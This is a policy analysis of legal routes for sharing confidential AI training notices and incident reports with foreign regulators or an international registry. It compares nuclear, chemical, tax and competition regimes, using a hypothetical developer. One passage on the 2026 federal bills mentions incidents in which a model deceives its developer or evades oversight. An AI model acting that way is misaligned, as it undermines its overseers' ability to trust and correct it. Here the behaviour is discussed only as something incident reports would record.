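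According to the 2026 report, the FTC has had only limited contact with Russian and Chinese agencies and none with Iranian or North Korean ones. Chinese officials proposed an agreement on voluntary cooperation in 2024, but nothing followed. A registry meant to reassure the United States about Chinese training runs needs the kind of exchange with China that this gateway has not produced, although the gateway covers consumer fraud rather than security.

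### Competition: a gateway that hardly anyone used

The International Antitrust Enforcement Assistance Act of 1994 lets the Justice Department and the FTC share confidential evidence with foreign competition authorities, and gather evidence for them, under a formal agreement. The only such agreement so far seems to be the one made with Australia in 1999.

The Act sets more thorough conditions than the other American laws. The foreign authority must offer comparable help, protect evidence at least as well as American law does, and return it afterwards. If confidentiality is breached, the authority must tell the American agency, which must tell the company, and the agreement ends unless the authority limits the harm and prevents a repetition. These terms would help Larkmoor more than a lawsuit against a foreign regulator would, and they could go into an AI statute almost unchanged.

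One reason so few countries signed may be a provision that allows evidence to be used for other important law enforcement purposes if the country that supplied it consents. In 2007 the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress had set up to review competition law, concluded that this provision had deterred other governments and recommended clarifying that agreements did not have to include it. The need for a formal agreement is probably another reason. The FTC has shared consumer files 175 times under a law that requires only written assurances in each case, though consumer fraud is also less politically sensitive than a dispute over a national champion.

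The Act also bars the American agencies from sharing the notices that companies must file before a large merger, though it lets them send evidence of a suspected cartel abroad. These notices are often what foreign authorities would most like to see. The agencies may share the same facts if they obtained them another way, such as by subpoena. Merger notices are the closest thing in competition law to Larkmoor's training notice, since both are mandatory even for companies not suspected of wrongdoing, arrive before the event and reveal plans that rivals would want to know.

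A competition agreement between the EU and Switzerland, signed in 2013 and in force since December 2014, lets each side's authority send the other evidence that it already holds, without the company's consent, if both are investigating the same or related conduct. The EU's earlier competition agreements, including those with the United States and Canada, generally did not let the Commission share confidential information without that consent. Under the Swiss agreement, the request must be in writing, and the authority that holds the evidence decides what is relevant. The recipient may use the evidence only to enforce competition law in that matter and may not use it to punish individuals.

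Some material still can't be shared without the company's consent, including what it supplied when it confessed to a cartel in return for leniency. The negotiators evidently feared that companies would stop confessing if their confessions could be shared across the border. An AI agreement may need a similar exception for voluntary incident reports. The Swiss agreement is evidence that the EU can share company secrets with a close neighbor without the company's consent, but it is a binding treaty that the Council concluded with the European Parliament's approval, rather than a memorandum signed by the Commission.

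### Waivers

In merger cases, agencies usually get around these limits by asking the companies for waivers. The Justice Department and the FTC published a joint model waiver in 2013, in which the company allows the American agency to discuss its confidential information and exchange documents with a named foreign authority. The waiver normally covers one matter and excludes legally privileged documents. The information stays confidential from everyone else, including journalists and competitors.

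Merging companies that need approval in both Washington and Brussels sign waivers because they don't want one authority to demand the sale of a factory that the other wants them to keep. Companies in cartel cases have less reason to sign, since evidence shared with a foreign authority may lead to a second fine. A company seeking leniency may sign a narrower waiver that lets the authorities coordinate the timing of their searches but not exchange its evidence.

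Larkmoor would probably sign a waiver if the British institute agreed to rely on CAISI's tests instead of repeating them, which could bring the release forward by weeks. But it would gain nothing obvious from telling a registry in February that a large run was about to start. The companies with the most to hide would be the most likely to refuse, so a registry built on waivers would have gaps where disclosure matters most. Governments could make the waiver a condition of something developers want, such as early government testing or permission to sell, but then it would not really be voluntary.

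A waiver also covers only the signer's own information. If Larkmoor rented its chips from a data center owner, the filing might contain the owner's secrets, in which case the owner would have to sign too.

### From a single case to a standing registry

Suppose Congress or the EU copied each of these gateways into AI law, changing only the subject matter. The British institute then asks for Larkmoor's January incident report and the notice of its March training run.

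| Model | Could the incident report go? | Could the training notice go? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment (2018) | Yes, if it matters to American national security work | Possibly, on the same test |
| Medicines (2012) | Doubtful, since nobody was hurt; the test scores are a better candidate | Only if Britain could demand the same facts itself |
| Securities (1990) | Yes, if the institute shows a need | Possibly, if a continuing need is enough |
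| Consumer protection (2006) | Only for an investigation | No |
| Competition (1994) | Only for an investigation, under a formal agreement | No, by analogy with merger notices |
| EU and Switzerland (2013) | Only if both sides are investigating | No |

The incident report is fairly easy to share under these laws because it concerns something that has already gone wrong. An official can point to the event, explain why the other government needs the details and leave out the rest. The training notice is harder to share because it concerns a model that does not exist yet and a company that may have done nothing wrong. If a law requires need or necessity, an official has to explain why the UK government must know about that particular training run, which is difficult because it usually wants to know about all of them.

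That answer could satisfy a law written for the purpose. A registry must be complete, so that a missing entry means no large run took place. If a gateway made officials justify each transfer, a missing entry could also mean that an official had decided not to share the run. The 2017 medicines commitment avoids this problem for factory inspections, and the ally process for foreign investment might avoid it for trends, and neither requires the United States to send every file.

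With so few frontier developers, a registry might receive a few dozen notices a year, which should be manageable given that securities regulators handle more than 6,000 exchanges. But a securities regulator usually sends one file to one counterpart that asked for it, whereas a registry might send each entry to every member at once, without a request. Members might also keep the entry after the reason for sending it had gone. The certification, use limits and leak procedures in these laws could still protect the entry at each destination, though they would have to work even in the weakest member state. The American gateways mostly avoid that difficulty by letting officials choose the recipient each time.

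## How nuclear, chemical and tax treaties protect company data

Governments regularly send company information abroad under three treaty systems, which cover nuclear, chemical and tax matters. Officials don't have to justify each transfer or suspect the company of anything. The governments agreed in advance how the recipient must protect the information, but the three systems differ widely in what other member states may see.

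### Nuclear safeguards

A plant that makes fuel for power stations may also help a country make a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 therefore requires members without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their civilian nuclear material. During the negotiations, industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would learn their companies' secrets while American competitors faced no inspections. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear plants to the same checks, except where national security was directly at stake.

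The standard safeguards agreement, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), bars the IAEA from sharing what it learns with any state, organization or person. The main exception is for the agency's own staff and its 35-state Board of Governors, who may receive specific information only as far as the agency's work requires. The agency may publish summary figures on a country's nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the countries concerned agree.

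The IAEA may request only the minimum information it needs. A state can ask inspectors to read especially sensitive design information on its own premises, so that no copy goes to the agency's headquarters in Vienna, but the state must keep it available in case they want to see it again. States can also object to individual inspectors, although the agency's Board may intervene if repeated refusals impede inspections.

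The IAEA's Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that 144 states had in force at the end of 2025, requires much broader declarations. They cover some research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make specialized equipment, and plans for the next ten years. In return, the agency must maintain a "stringent regime" for protecting secrets, which its Board approves and periodically reviews. The regime includes employment conditions for staff and procedures for breaches. During a visit, the state can ask for "managed access", such as covering a machine or keeping inspectors out of part of a building, as long as the inspectors can still check for undeclared nuclear work.

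Suppose an American company builds hot cells, the shielded rooms in which workers handle radioactive material by remote control. Its information would travel as follows:

1. The company reports the location and scale of the work to the Commerce Department. The U.S. Code's *Protection of confidentiality of information* (2021) exempts everything reported under the protocol from public records requests, so the company doesn't have to show that a competitor could use it.
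2. Officials check whether national security requires them to leave the site out. The President must give Congress a list of new sites at least 60 days before declaring them, and certify that every agency with a security interest has examined each one.
3. The United States sends its declaration to the IAEA, where staff who need the information can read it. Other governments normally can't.
4. If inspectors visit, American officials accompany them the whole time.

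The protocol also lets the IAEA compare two countries' accounts of the same shipment. A country reports its exports of certain equipment every quarter, and the agency can ask the importing country to confirm them. The importer learns little, because it already knows what arrived. A registry could use the same method to find a training run that a developer had split between two countries, without showing either country the other's full filing.

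### The American security exclusion

The United States joined the Additional Protocol voluntarily, according to the findings in the U.S. Code's *22 USC 8101*, and it decides for itself what to exclude. The U.S. Code's *Title 22* bars the government from declaring Defense or Energy Department sites of direct national security significance and from giving the IAEA classified information. The procurement rule *National security exclusion* also requires the program manager to assess the security risk when a contractor tells the Defense Department that it has something to report.

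An American negotiator would probably want the same exclusion in an AI registry, at least for models on classified networks. The exclusion does little damage to nuclear safeguards because everyone knows the United States has nuclear weapons, and inspections exist mainly to find out whether other countries are building them. With an AI registry, other countries would most want to check the United States and China. If either could omit a training run by calling it military, the others could learn very little from a missing entry.

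The IAEA's reports to its Board on Iran regularly leak to news agencies within hours, and in November 2012 hackers broke into an old IAEA server and posted contact details of experts who had worked with the agency. The reports concern a government's conduct more than any company's technology, but the leaks show how hard it is to keep a document private once dozens of governments have it.

### Chemical weapons declarations

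Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore requires its 193 member states to tell the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) about civilian plants as well as weapons.

The owner of a phosgene plant in Texas reports the previous year's production to the Commerce Department. The declaration that goes to The Hague needs to give only a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, which is enough to show which plants merit an inspection. AI filings could use ranges too. Larkmoor might report a run of between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, which would make it harder for a competitor to calculate the run's end date.

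The American statute on the Chemical Weapons Convention has the kind of disclosure provision that a registry would need. *Title 22* of the U.S. Code exempts confidential business information from public records requests but provides that it "shall be disclosed" to the OPCW and to other member states as the convention requires. Officials don't have to find that another member state needs the information. The Commerce Department's regulation, reprinted by CustomsMobile, contains the same requirement.

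The statute is much stricter about other recipients. Before releasing the plant's information more widely in the national interest, the government must normally give the owner 30 days' notice, and a hearing if the owner objects. Anyone in government who willfully gives the information to an unauthorized person, knowing that the law forbids it, faces up to five years in prison, compared with one year under the Trade Secrets Act. Congress extended these rules to the OPCW's staff, though their immunity would usually prevent prosecution.

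### Classification and staff secrecy at the OPCW

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the convention, treats information as confidential if the state that supplied it asks for that. The Director-General can also decide that a leak would do damage. The organization's policy on confidentiality, published by the OPCW (2019), then sorts the information into three levels:

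| Level | Likely harm from a leak | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state's or company's interests | General reports on inspections, routine letters |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Unpublished production technology, inspection reports |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Chemical samples, process diagrams, lists of customers and the quantities they bought |

A state's declarations can fall into any of the three levels, depending on how sensitive the state considers them. The level determines how carefully a reader must guard a document, not who may read it. The annex requires the OPCW to routinely give member states one another's declarations so that each can judge whether the others are complying. As members, China and Iran can receive the Texas plant's declaration even if the United States has marked it Highly Protected.

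Each recipient must protect the information at least as well as it protects its own comparable information, and must explain on request how it does so. The OPCW does not check a country's security before sending it anything, so the Texas company depends on the practices of 192 foreign governments.

The most sensitive details can stay at the plant. Inspectors may read process diagrams and customer lists there, and the owner can keep the documents locked up between visits. Inspectors may not record information they come across that is unrelated to the convention. Where possible, the OPCW also stores information in a form that does not directly identify the plant.

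OPCW employees sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the following five years. The annex separately forbids them to disclose confidential information at any time after they leave. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives access to confidential information about its territory.

The Director-General must promptly investigate if there are sufficient signs of a breach or a member state alleges one. The Director-General can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. A special commission appointed by the member states handles breaches that involve both a member state and the organization. A company would probably need its government to raise the matter there, and the commission doesn't seem to have decided a case yet.

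### Who pays for an inspector's leak

The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex exempts the OPCW from liability for its staff's breaches of confidentiality. Nuclear safeguards allow slightly more recourse. The IAEA and its inspectors have immunity in national courts, but under the standard safeguards agreement a state, though not a company, can take a dispute with the agency to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding.

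Congress filled this gap for American chemical companies in 1998. Under *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, a company can sue the United States for taking its property if an OPCW inspector reveals its secret without authorization, as though an American official had revealed it. The company must give a year's notice before suing, and the government must seek redress through diplomacy during that year. In court, the company only has to establish an initial case, which the government must then disprove. The government can't claim sovereign immunity.

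The United States then tries to recover its money. It can sue the inspector's home country if that country directed the inspector's actions and refuses to reimburse the United States. It must also impose sanctions for at least ten years on the inspector and on any foreign company that knowingly helped with the leak. Governments that helped face at least five years of sanctions unless the President waives them. Full compensation can end the sanctions early.

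A similar law would give Larkmoor a far better claim than it has under ordinary law. However, the right to sue over a taking covers only the acts of OPCW staff and American officials. If the Texas plant's declaration leaked from another country's foreign ministry, the owner would have no such claim. A registry that showed entries to all its members would have the same gap, and those members would probably be a bigger risk than the registry's small staff.

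### Two breaches at the OPCW

The OPCW's best-known breaches involved political investigations, not companies. In April 2018 it was examining the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read publicly from a confidential laboratory report and suggested that the poison was not the chemical Britain had named but a different one. The day before, the Dutch authorities had caught four Russian agents trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network. According to *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026), the chemical Lavrov named came from a control sample that the OPCW used to check the laboratory's work.

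The OPCW had to explain the control sample in public, but Russia doesn't seem to have faced any formal penalty. A registry could have the same problem if a government quoted one misleading line of Larkmoor's incident report, because the secretariat could correct the false impression only by revealing more of the report.

The other breach concerned the OPCW's investigation of a 2018 chemical attack in Douma, Syria. In May 2019, an inspector's unofficial engineering assessment, which disputed the prevailing account of the attack, appeared on a website. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that the inspector had given university professors a USB drive containing Highly Protected files. A second inspector, after leaving the organization, had discussed such information with staff who did not need to know it. Both inspectors refused to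 cooperate, and the investigators could not establish who had sent the assessment to the website. The OPCW responded by requiring staff to take training and to declare each year that they understood their duties.

The second inspector, Brendan Whelan, challenged the OPCW's decision before an International Labour Organization tribunal that hears staff disputes at many international bodies. Whelan (2026) writes that the tribunal ordered the OPCW to reverse his sanction and pay damages. *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* puts the damages at €20,000 and explains that the judges faulted the disciplinary procedure. They did not rule on what had happened in Douma.

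The case embarrassed the OPCW and shows why secrecy rules need a fair procedure behind them. If a registry's staff believe that their managers are ignoring a dangerous training run, and they have no authorized way to tell the member states, some of them will probably tell a journalist.

### Tax information

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments short of money became much less tolerant of bank secrecy. They opened an existing convention on mutual assistance in tax matters to countries around the world, and in 2017 many of them began automatically exchanging details of foreigners' bank accounts every year. Large multinationals must also report their sales, profits, taxes and number of employees in each country, and tax authorities exchange these reports too.

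A Japanese manufacturer with sales of more than €750 million and a subsidiary in Bulgaria files its report with Japan's tax authority, which encrypts a copy and sends it to Bulgaria's. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) provides the transmission system, but there is no central database that could be stolen.

Article 22 of the convention protects the report once it arrives. International Tax Review's *Exchange of tax and financial information in Bulgaria* describes Bulgaria's duty to treat it as secret. Bulgaria may show the report only to the officials and courts that deal with taxes, and needs Japan's permission to pass it to another country. But courts may discuss the information in public hearings.

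Governments require security checks as well as the recipient's promise. The Global Forum, a group of tax authorities that the OECD hosts, assesses each country's data security before that country can receive data automatically, and again once exchanges are under way. Some countries have had to fix problems before they could receive data, according to the OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019).

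### The Bulgarian breach of 2019

Bulgaria had been receiving data under this system when, on July 15, 2019, a hacker gave the media a large amount of data taken from its revenue agency. Tax Notes reported that the leak included information about some 4 million living Bulgarians, 1.1 million dead ones, and some foreign people and companies. Bulgaria confirmed that some of the leaked data had come from other governments. The hacker had broken into the agency's own network, not the OECD's transmission system.

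The Global Forum suspended exchanges with Bulgaria as soon as it learned of the breach and sent security experts. Countries no longer had to send Bulgaria data until reviewers were satisfied that it had fixed the problems. The Swiss State Secretariat for International Finance announced that Switzerland would withhold the 2018 account data its banks had just supplied. On August 28, Bulgaria's data protection authority fined the revenue agency €2.6 million, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *National Revenue Agency*.

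Bulgaria still had to send multinationals' reports abroad. In December 2019 its revenue agency told taxpayers that it would keep doing so but would not receive any reports from other countries, according to Diacron's *Interim measures for non-reciprocal status for automatic exchange of CbC reports* (2020). The Japanese manufacturer's next report would therefore have stayed in Japan. A 2022 OECD review found that Bulgaria's partners had no concerns about how it transmitted data.

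Victims could also sue. In a claim arising from this breach, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a person's fear of future misuse of her data can count as damage. But EU data protection law does not cover companies, so the ruling would not help the Japanese manufacturer.

### The three systems compared

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data? | The supplying state and the IAEA; some design data stays on site | The supplying state, the OPCW and other member states; some documents stay at the plant | The sending and receiving tax authorities |
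| What can other members see? | Very little, apart from what the Board needs | One another's declarations | Only what a partner sends them |
| Who is liable? | A state may take the IAEA to arbitration | Not the OPCW; the US government may have to compensate American companies | Usually the authority that leaked, under its own country's law |
| What happens after a breach? | Procedures that the IAEA's Board approves | An investigation, discipline and possibly a waiver of immunity | Partners stop sending data until reviewers approve the repairs |

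The nuclear rules protect companies the most, but other governments have to trust the IAEA's conclusions because they can't examine the evidence. The chemical rules let governments check for themselves, but company information goes to many more places. The tax system responded most forcefully to a breach because the senders could still withhold the next year's data, though doing so wouldn't have helped anyone whose information was already on the internet.

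### Where AI differs

The OPCW can sometimes protect a company by leaving out its name, since there are thousands of declared chemical plants. There are too few frontier developers for that to work, and their suppliers would also be easy to identify. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of dual-use nuclear equipment covered by international export guidelines has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Even if an entry named no companies, a reader could still work out whose chips the developer was using.

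The industry's small size also makes staffing harder. A registry would try to hire inspectors who understand frontier training, and many of them would have worked for one developer and might later join another. A former inspector who disclosed no documents could still remember what a competitor was planning. Secrecy agreements like the OPCW's don't stop inspectors from going to work for another developer.

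Leaked AI secrets are also easier to use than leaked nuclear secrets. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, but Pakistan still needed years to build working centrifuges and enrich uranium. Someone who stole a model's weights could run a copy almost immediately on rented chips. A registry should therefore avoid collecting weights, especially since Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had security good enough to reliably stop criminal groups or malicious insiders.

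The sample filing contains no weights, and most entries are short. Reading documents on site would work well for Larkmoor's network plans or test logs, which are too long to memorize. It would not protect the start date, because an inspector could remember it. A delay would protect the date better, since the secretariat could learn it in February and tell the member states only after Larkmoor had released the model.

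The hardest difference to deal with is that the registry's members may be direct rivals in AI. China gains little from knowing how much phosgene a Texas plant makes, but it could gain a lot from knowing when an American developer will finish its next model. The United States could likewise gain a lot from knowing a Chinese developer's schedule. Nuclear safeguards let a country reject proposed inspectors. If the registry's members had a similar right, China and the United States could each reject the other's inspectors, and the registry would then have to rely on experts from countries with few or no frontier developers.

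Suspension would also be a weaker threat for an AI registry. Bulgaria wanted foreign tax data and could get it back by improving its security, and its partners could manage without Bulgaria in the meantime. A registry that stopped sending entries to the United States or China would risk losing that country's filings, which would cover a large share of the world's frontier training runs. Belfield suggests making access to advanced chips depend on joining an international system. That would give most countries a strong reason to comply, but it would put much less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips.

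## The legal changes and agreements a registry would need

A registry could start work before any legislature acts, but it would have little information about a training run until the run was over. It would need new law in the United States, and probably in the EU, to get complete entries on time. Its members would also have to agree on how to protect the information they receive.

### What a registry could do without new law

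A registry could identify the companies from public sources. In March 2027 it could find Larkmoor on New York's list of large developers, read the safety framework on its website and estimate the size of the Ohio data center from satellite images. Larkmoor would publish its state-mandated transparency report when it released the model. Such reports cover release dates, risk assessments and intended uses, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The registry's entry on Larkmoor would therefore be nearly empty in March, when a warning would be most useful, and fairly good after the release.

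Governments could also send aggregated figures. Statistical agencies often withhold a total if fewer than three companies contributed to it, because if there were only two, each could subtract its own figure to learn the other's. Belfield expects only a handful of companies to make frontier training runs, once or twice a year each. A worldwide annual total might include at least three companies, but a quarterly American total often would not.

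If the developer signs a waiver, CAISI could send most of an unclassified filing. But the waiver has to name the recipients, and if every member can read an entry, they are all recipients. Larkmoor might accept British readers but refuse Chinese ones. The registry could publish a standard form on which developers mark which fields they agree to share and with whom, and CAISI could attach the form to its testing agreements.

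A developer can also file with the registry directly, provided the notice contains no export-controlled technology. The secrecy laws that bind officials don't apply then, because no official discloses anything. Competition law might apply if developers could read one another's entries, because rivals who exchange release plans may be colluding. According to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), a Senate bill introduced on July 23 would establish how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models. For now, the safest design would hide each developer's entry from the others.

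### Lodging a fingerprint now and checking it later

A developer that won't reveal its plans in February can still commit itself to a fixed account of them. It does so by lodging a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file:

1. Larkmoor puts its notice in a standard format and adds a long random number. It keeps both secret.
2. It runs the file through a public formula such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same result, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the hash or to make a different file that matches it.
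3. Larkmoor sends the registry only the 64 characters, and the registry records the date.
4. After releasing the model, Larkmoor gives the registry the notice and the random number.
5. The registry repeats the calculation. If the results match, this is the notice that Larkmoor had in February.

A long random number prevents guessing by creating too many combinations to try. Without it, a rival who knew the rest of the wording might have to test only 365 plausible start dates, 1,000 chip counts and 100 compute figures. An ordinary computer could try all 36.5 million combinations within minutes.

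Larkmoor could hash each line separately, with a new random number for each, and later reveal the start date without revealing the security measures. Two governments could compare hashes to confirm that they hold the same notice without showing it to each other. This works only if Larkmoor sent both the identical file, since even an extra comma would change the hash.

A matching hash proves only that a document is unchanged. If Larkmoor understated its compute tenfold in February, the false notice would still match in June. Larkmoor could also lodge hashes of two different notices and later reveal the more convenient one, so the registry should accept only one numbered notice per run. Larkmoor could also refuse to reveal anything, unless a law or contract required it to. The method is most useful for stopping a company from rewriting its risk assessment after an accident.

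### The sample filing, line by line

Suppose that CAISI received the sample filing in February 2027 under a promise of confidentiality, without relying on the Defense Production Act, and that nobody has classified it. The last two rows of the table cover material that might accompany the test results. "Open with consent" means that Larkmoor must sign a waiver naming the recipient.

| Field | Foreign regulator | International body | Main reason |
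|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Open now | Open now | Public |
| Start date | Open with consent | Open with consent | Secret until release |
| Planned compute | Open with consent | Open with consent | Secret until release |
| Chip count | Open with consent | Open with consent | Concerns Larkmoor's equipment |
| Data center location | Open now | Open now | Visible from the road |
| Security measures | Open with consent | Open with consent | Concern Larkmoor's operations |
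| Larkmoor's own test scores | Open with consent | Open with consent | CAISI obtained them in confidence |
| Safety incident | Open with consent | Open with consent | Probably concerns Larkmoor's operations |
| Attack code from the tests | Open with consent, if export rules allow | Closed without an export license | The export exception covers cooperating governments but no AI body |
| Score on the NSA's benchmark | Closed | Closed | Larkmoor can't waive classification |

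Whether a filing can be shared depends on who holds the copy. Larkmoor's consent alone would not allow Commerce to share a notice it had collected under the Defense Production Act. The AI Office could send its copy to a foreign regulator without Larkmoor's consent if it had a confidentiality arrangement with that regulator, but it probably could not send the copy to an international body. California probably could not share its copy of the incident report with either, while New York arguably could share its copy with a foreign regulator.

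Larkmoor therefore controls nearly everything a registry would want before the model's release. That is acceptable for cooperation between two testing institutes, but not for a registry that has to be complete.

### A US statute

A law that only permitted sharing would produce few American entries, since no federal rule now requires Larkmoor to report its start date or chip count. Congress would have to require the notice as well as authorize its transfer. The transfer clause could be short:

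> Notwithstanding section 1905 of title 18, section 3710a of title 15, section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, or any successor provision, the Secretary of Commerce shall send each training notice to the designated registry, and may send other filings to the registry or a certified foreign authority, under an agreement that meets the requirements of this Act.

The numbers refer to the Trade Secrets Act, the law on cooperative research and the secrecy clause. Naming these laws prevents an argument that Congress meant to leave the older bans in place. The reference to successors is needed because a pending bill would renumber the secrecy clause. "Shall" requires officials to share every notice, without first finding that another country needs it. "May" gives them some discretion over incident reports and test results, which vary much more in how dangerous they are.

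The statute would also have to exempt the filings from public records requests, including filings that other countries send to Washington. A secrecy statute enacted since 2009 qualifies under FOIA only if it cites the relevant paragraph of FOIA, a requirement drafters can easily miss. Applying the law only to filings made after it passes would weaken developers' claims for compensation. If Congress excluded classified runs, it could require the President to report their number, so that other members would at least know how many runs were missing from the registry.

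### Changes in the EU and the states

The Commission could begin without an amendment by making an arrangement with a few foreign regulators under Article 78(5). Sending filings to a registry with its own secretariat would require a treaty or an amendment adding international organizations to the permitted recipients. The amendment should also make supplying the registry one of the Commission's tasks under the AI Act, so that the Commission could collect information for that purpose and more easily show that a transfer was necessary. The deletion rule would need an exception for the registry's copy.

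The EU can amend the Act fairly quickly when its institutions agree. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it took effect the following July.

California and Illinois would have to add a foreign recipient to their lists of who may receive incident reports, and create a similar list for summaries of internal-use risk. New York could start by defining "other governmental entities" in a regulation. To stay out of foreign policy, each state could limit transfers to authorities the Secretary of Commerce has certified. California should also extend the exceptions to its waiver rule to the same recipients. These changes would help with incident reports and summaries but not with training notices, which the states don't collect.

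### Executive agreement, Act of Congress or treaty

In American constitutional law, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Presidents conclude most international agreements without that vote, either under a statute or on their own authority. A registry might need several kinds of legal instrument:

| Step | Minimum needed in the United States |
|---|---|
| Exchange public facts and testing methods | A nonbinding memorandum |
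| Send filings that a developer has agreed to share | A memorandum and a waiver |
| Send protected filings without consent | An Act of Congress, then an executive agreement under it |
| Require notice of training runs | An Act of Congress, or a new rule under the Defense Production Act |
| Give the registry immunity from lawsuits | An Act of Congress or a treaty |
| Let foreign inspectors demand entry or order a pause | An Act of Congress, probably with a treaty |

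An executive agreement made on the President's own authority is enough if it only records how agencies will use their existing powers. It can't safely override the Trade Secrets Act, and it can't create a crime or spend money that Congress has not provided. Immunity for an international organization also requires a treaty or an Act of Congress, because a 1945 law lets the President designate an organization for immunity only if the United States takes part in it under one or the other.

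A treaty would probably still need a statute to take effect in American courts, and completing both can take years. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law on company reports until October 1998. The United States signed the nuclear Additional Protocol in 1998, but the protocol did not take effect for the country until 2009. For a registry that only stores information, an Act of Congress with an executive agreement made under it would probably be faster and work just as well.

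Neither a treaty nor an executive agreement guarantees that the United States will stay in the registry. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, and they can also end executive agreements. A statute is harder to undo, so if a later President left the registry, developers would still have to file with the Commerce Department, and their filings would still be exempt from public records requests.

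### The federal bills of 2026

Several federal proposals from 2026 would create new AI filings, but no published text or summary of them mentions sending a filing to a foreign government or an international body. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, they and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill based on that draft, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

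Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a third proposal, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026). On September 18, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were also negotiating a bill but had published no text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

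| Proposal | What the government would receive | Who else could receive it | Protection from public requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Incident reports within 15 days; audit reports | State attorneys general who opt in | A confidential reporting channel |
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports within 72 hours; summaries of internal-use risk; ownership statements; independent assessments | State attorneys general who opt in | Assessments only |
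| AI Incident Reporting Act | Incident reports within 7 days | Other US agencies, including intelligence agencies | Yes, including under state and local law |
| American AI Security Act | NSA access to models before release | Not reported | Not reported |
| Senate draft | Possibly proof of "reasonable steps" to prevent harm | Not published | Not published |

The Great American AI Act's section on international cooperation concerns technical standards. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office describes coalitions with like-minded governments that would promote American standards, work together on research and share cybersecurity best practices. The draft excludes China unless the US Trade Representative certifies that it complies with World Trade Organization rules. A court would be unlikely to read a duty to share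 best practices as permission to share a company's incident report.

The FRONTIER Act would limit access to incident reports and summaries with the same need-to-know wording as California and Illinois, which is an equally weak basis for a foreign transfer. The bill exempts only the independent assessments from public records requests, and it omits the required citation to a specific paragraph of FOIA, though a court might still honor the exemption's obvious purpose. The AI Incident Reporting Act includes that citation and exempts everything developers submit under it. A foreign government would be safer sending its own filings to an American agency whose rules followed that model.

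Neither House bill would give a registry the notice of training runs it needs. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would register their owners, offices and contacts each year, but not their training runs. One provision would help foreign governments even without a legal gateway for sharing filings. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development of a dangerous model and would have to publish any final order, with redactions.

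The proposals also differ on whether Larkmoor would have to report its January incident. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Great American AI Act's definition of an incident doesn't include a model deceiving its developer. The FRONTIER Act includes deception only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Moran's bill covers any attempt by a model to evade oversight or deceive its operators outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, but only if Commerce has designated the model as covered.

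The FRONTIER Act might also cut off the state filings. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas that include incident reporting. Existing state laws arguably survive because the bar covers only "new" obligations, but *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the sponsor's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as displaced. If the summary is right, New York would have few new reports to share through its loosely worded gateway. State attorneys general could still receive the federal reports, and the bill does not expressly limit with whom they may share those reports.

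The American AI Security Act would probably make sharing harder. According to Mills, developers would have to give the NSA full access to their models so it could evaluate whether they could be used in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA would presumably classify many of its findings, and a waiver would not cover those. The Senate draft's effect on sharing is harder to judge. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were debating whether the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps against harm. That proof could be more detailed than any current filing, so its confidentiality rules would matter a great deal.

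### Terms of the information agreement

A statute can permit a transfer without settling what the recipient may do afterwards. The registry's members would have to agree on at least these terms:

1. Members may use entries only to check that developers have declared their large runs and to respond to dangerous incidents. They may not use an entry to investigate or fine a developer unless the sending government agrees.
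2. A recipient needs the sender's written consent before it shows an entry to anyone else, including another ministry of its own government.
3. Each member must have a law that lets it refuse public requests for foreign filings, and must tell the sender about any request or court order. British officials, for example, can withhold information that another state supplied in confidence, but under that exemption they must weigh the public interest first.
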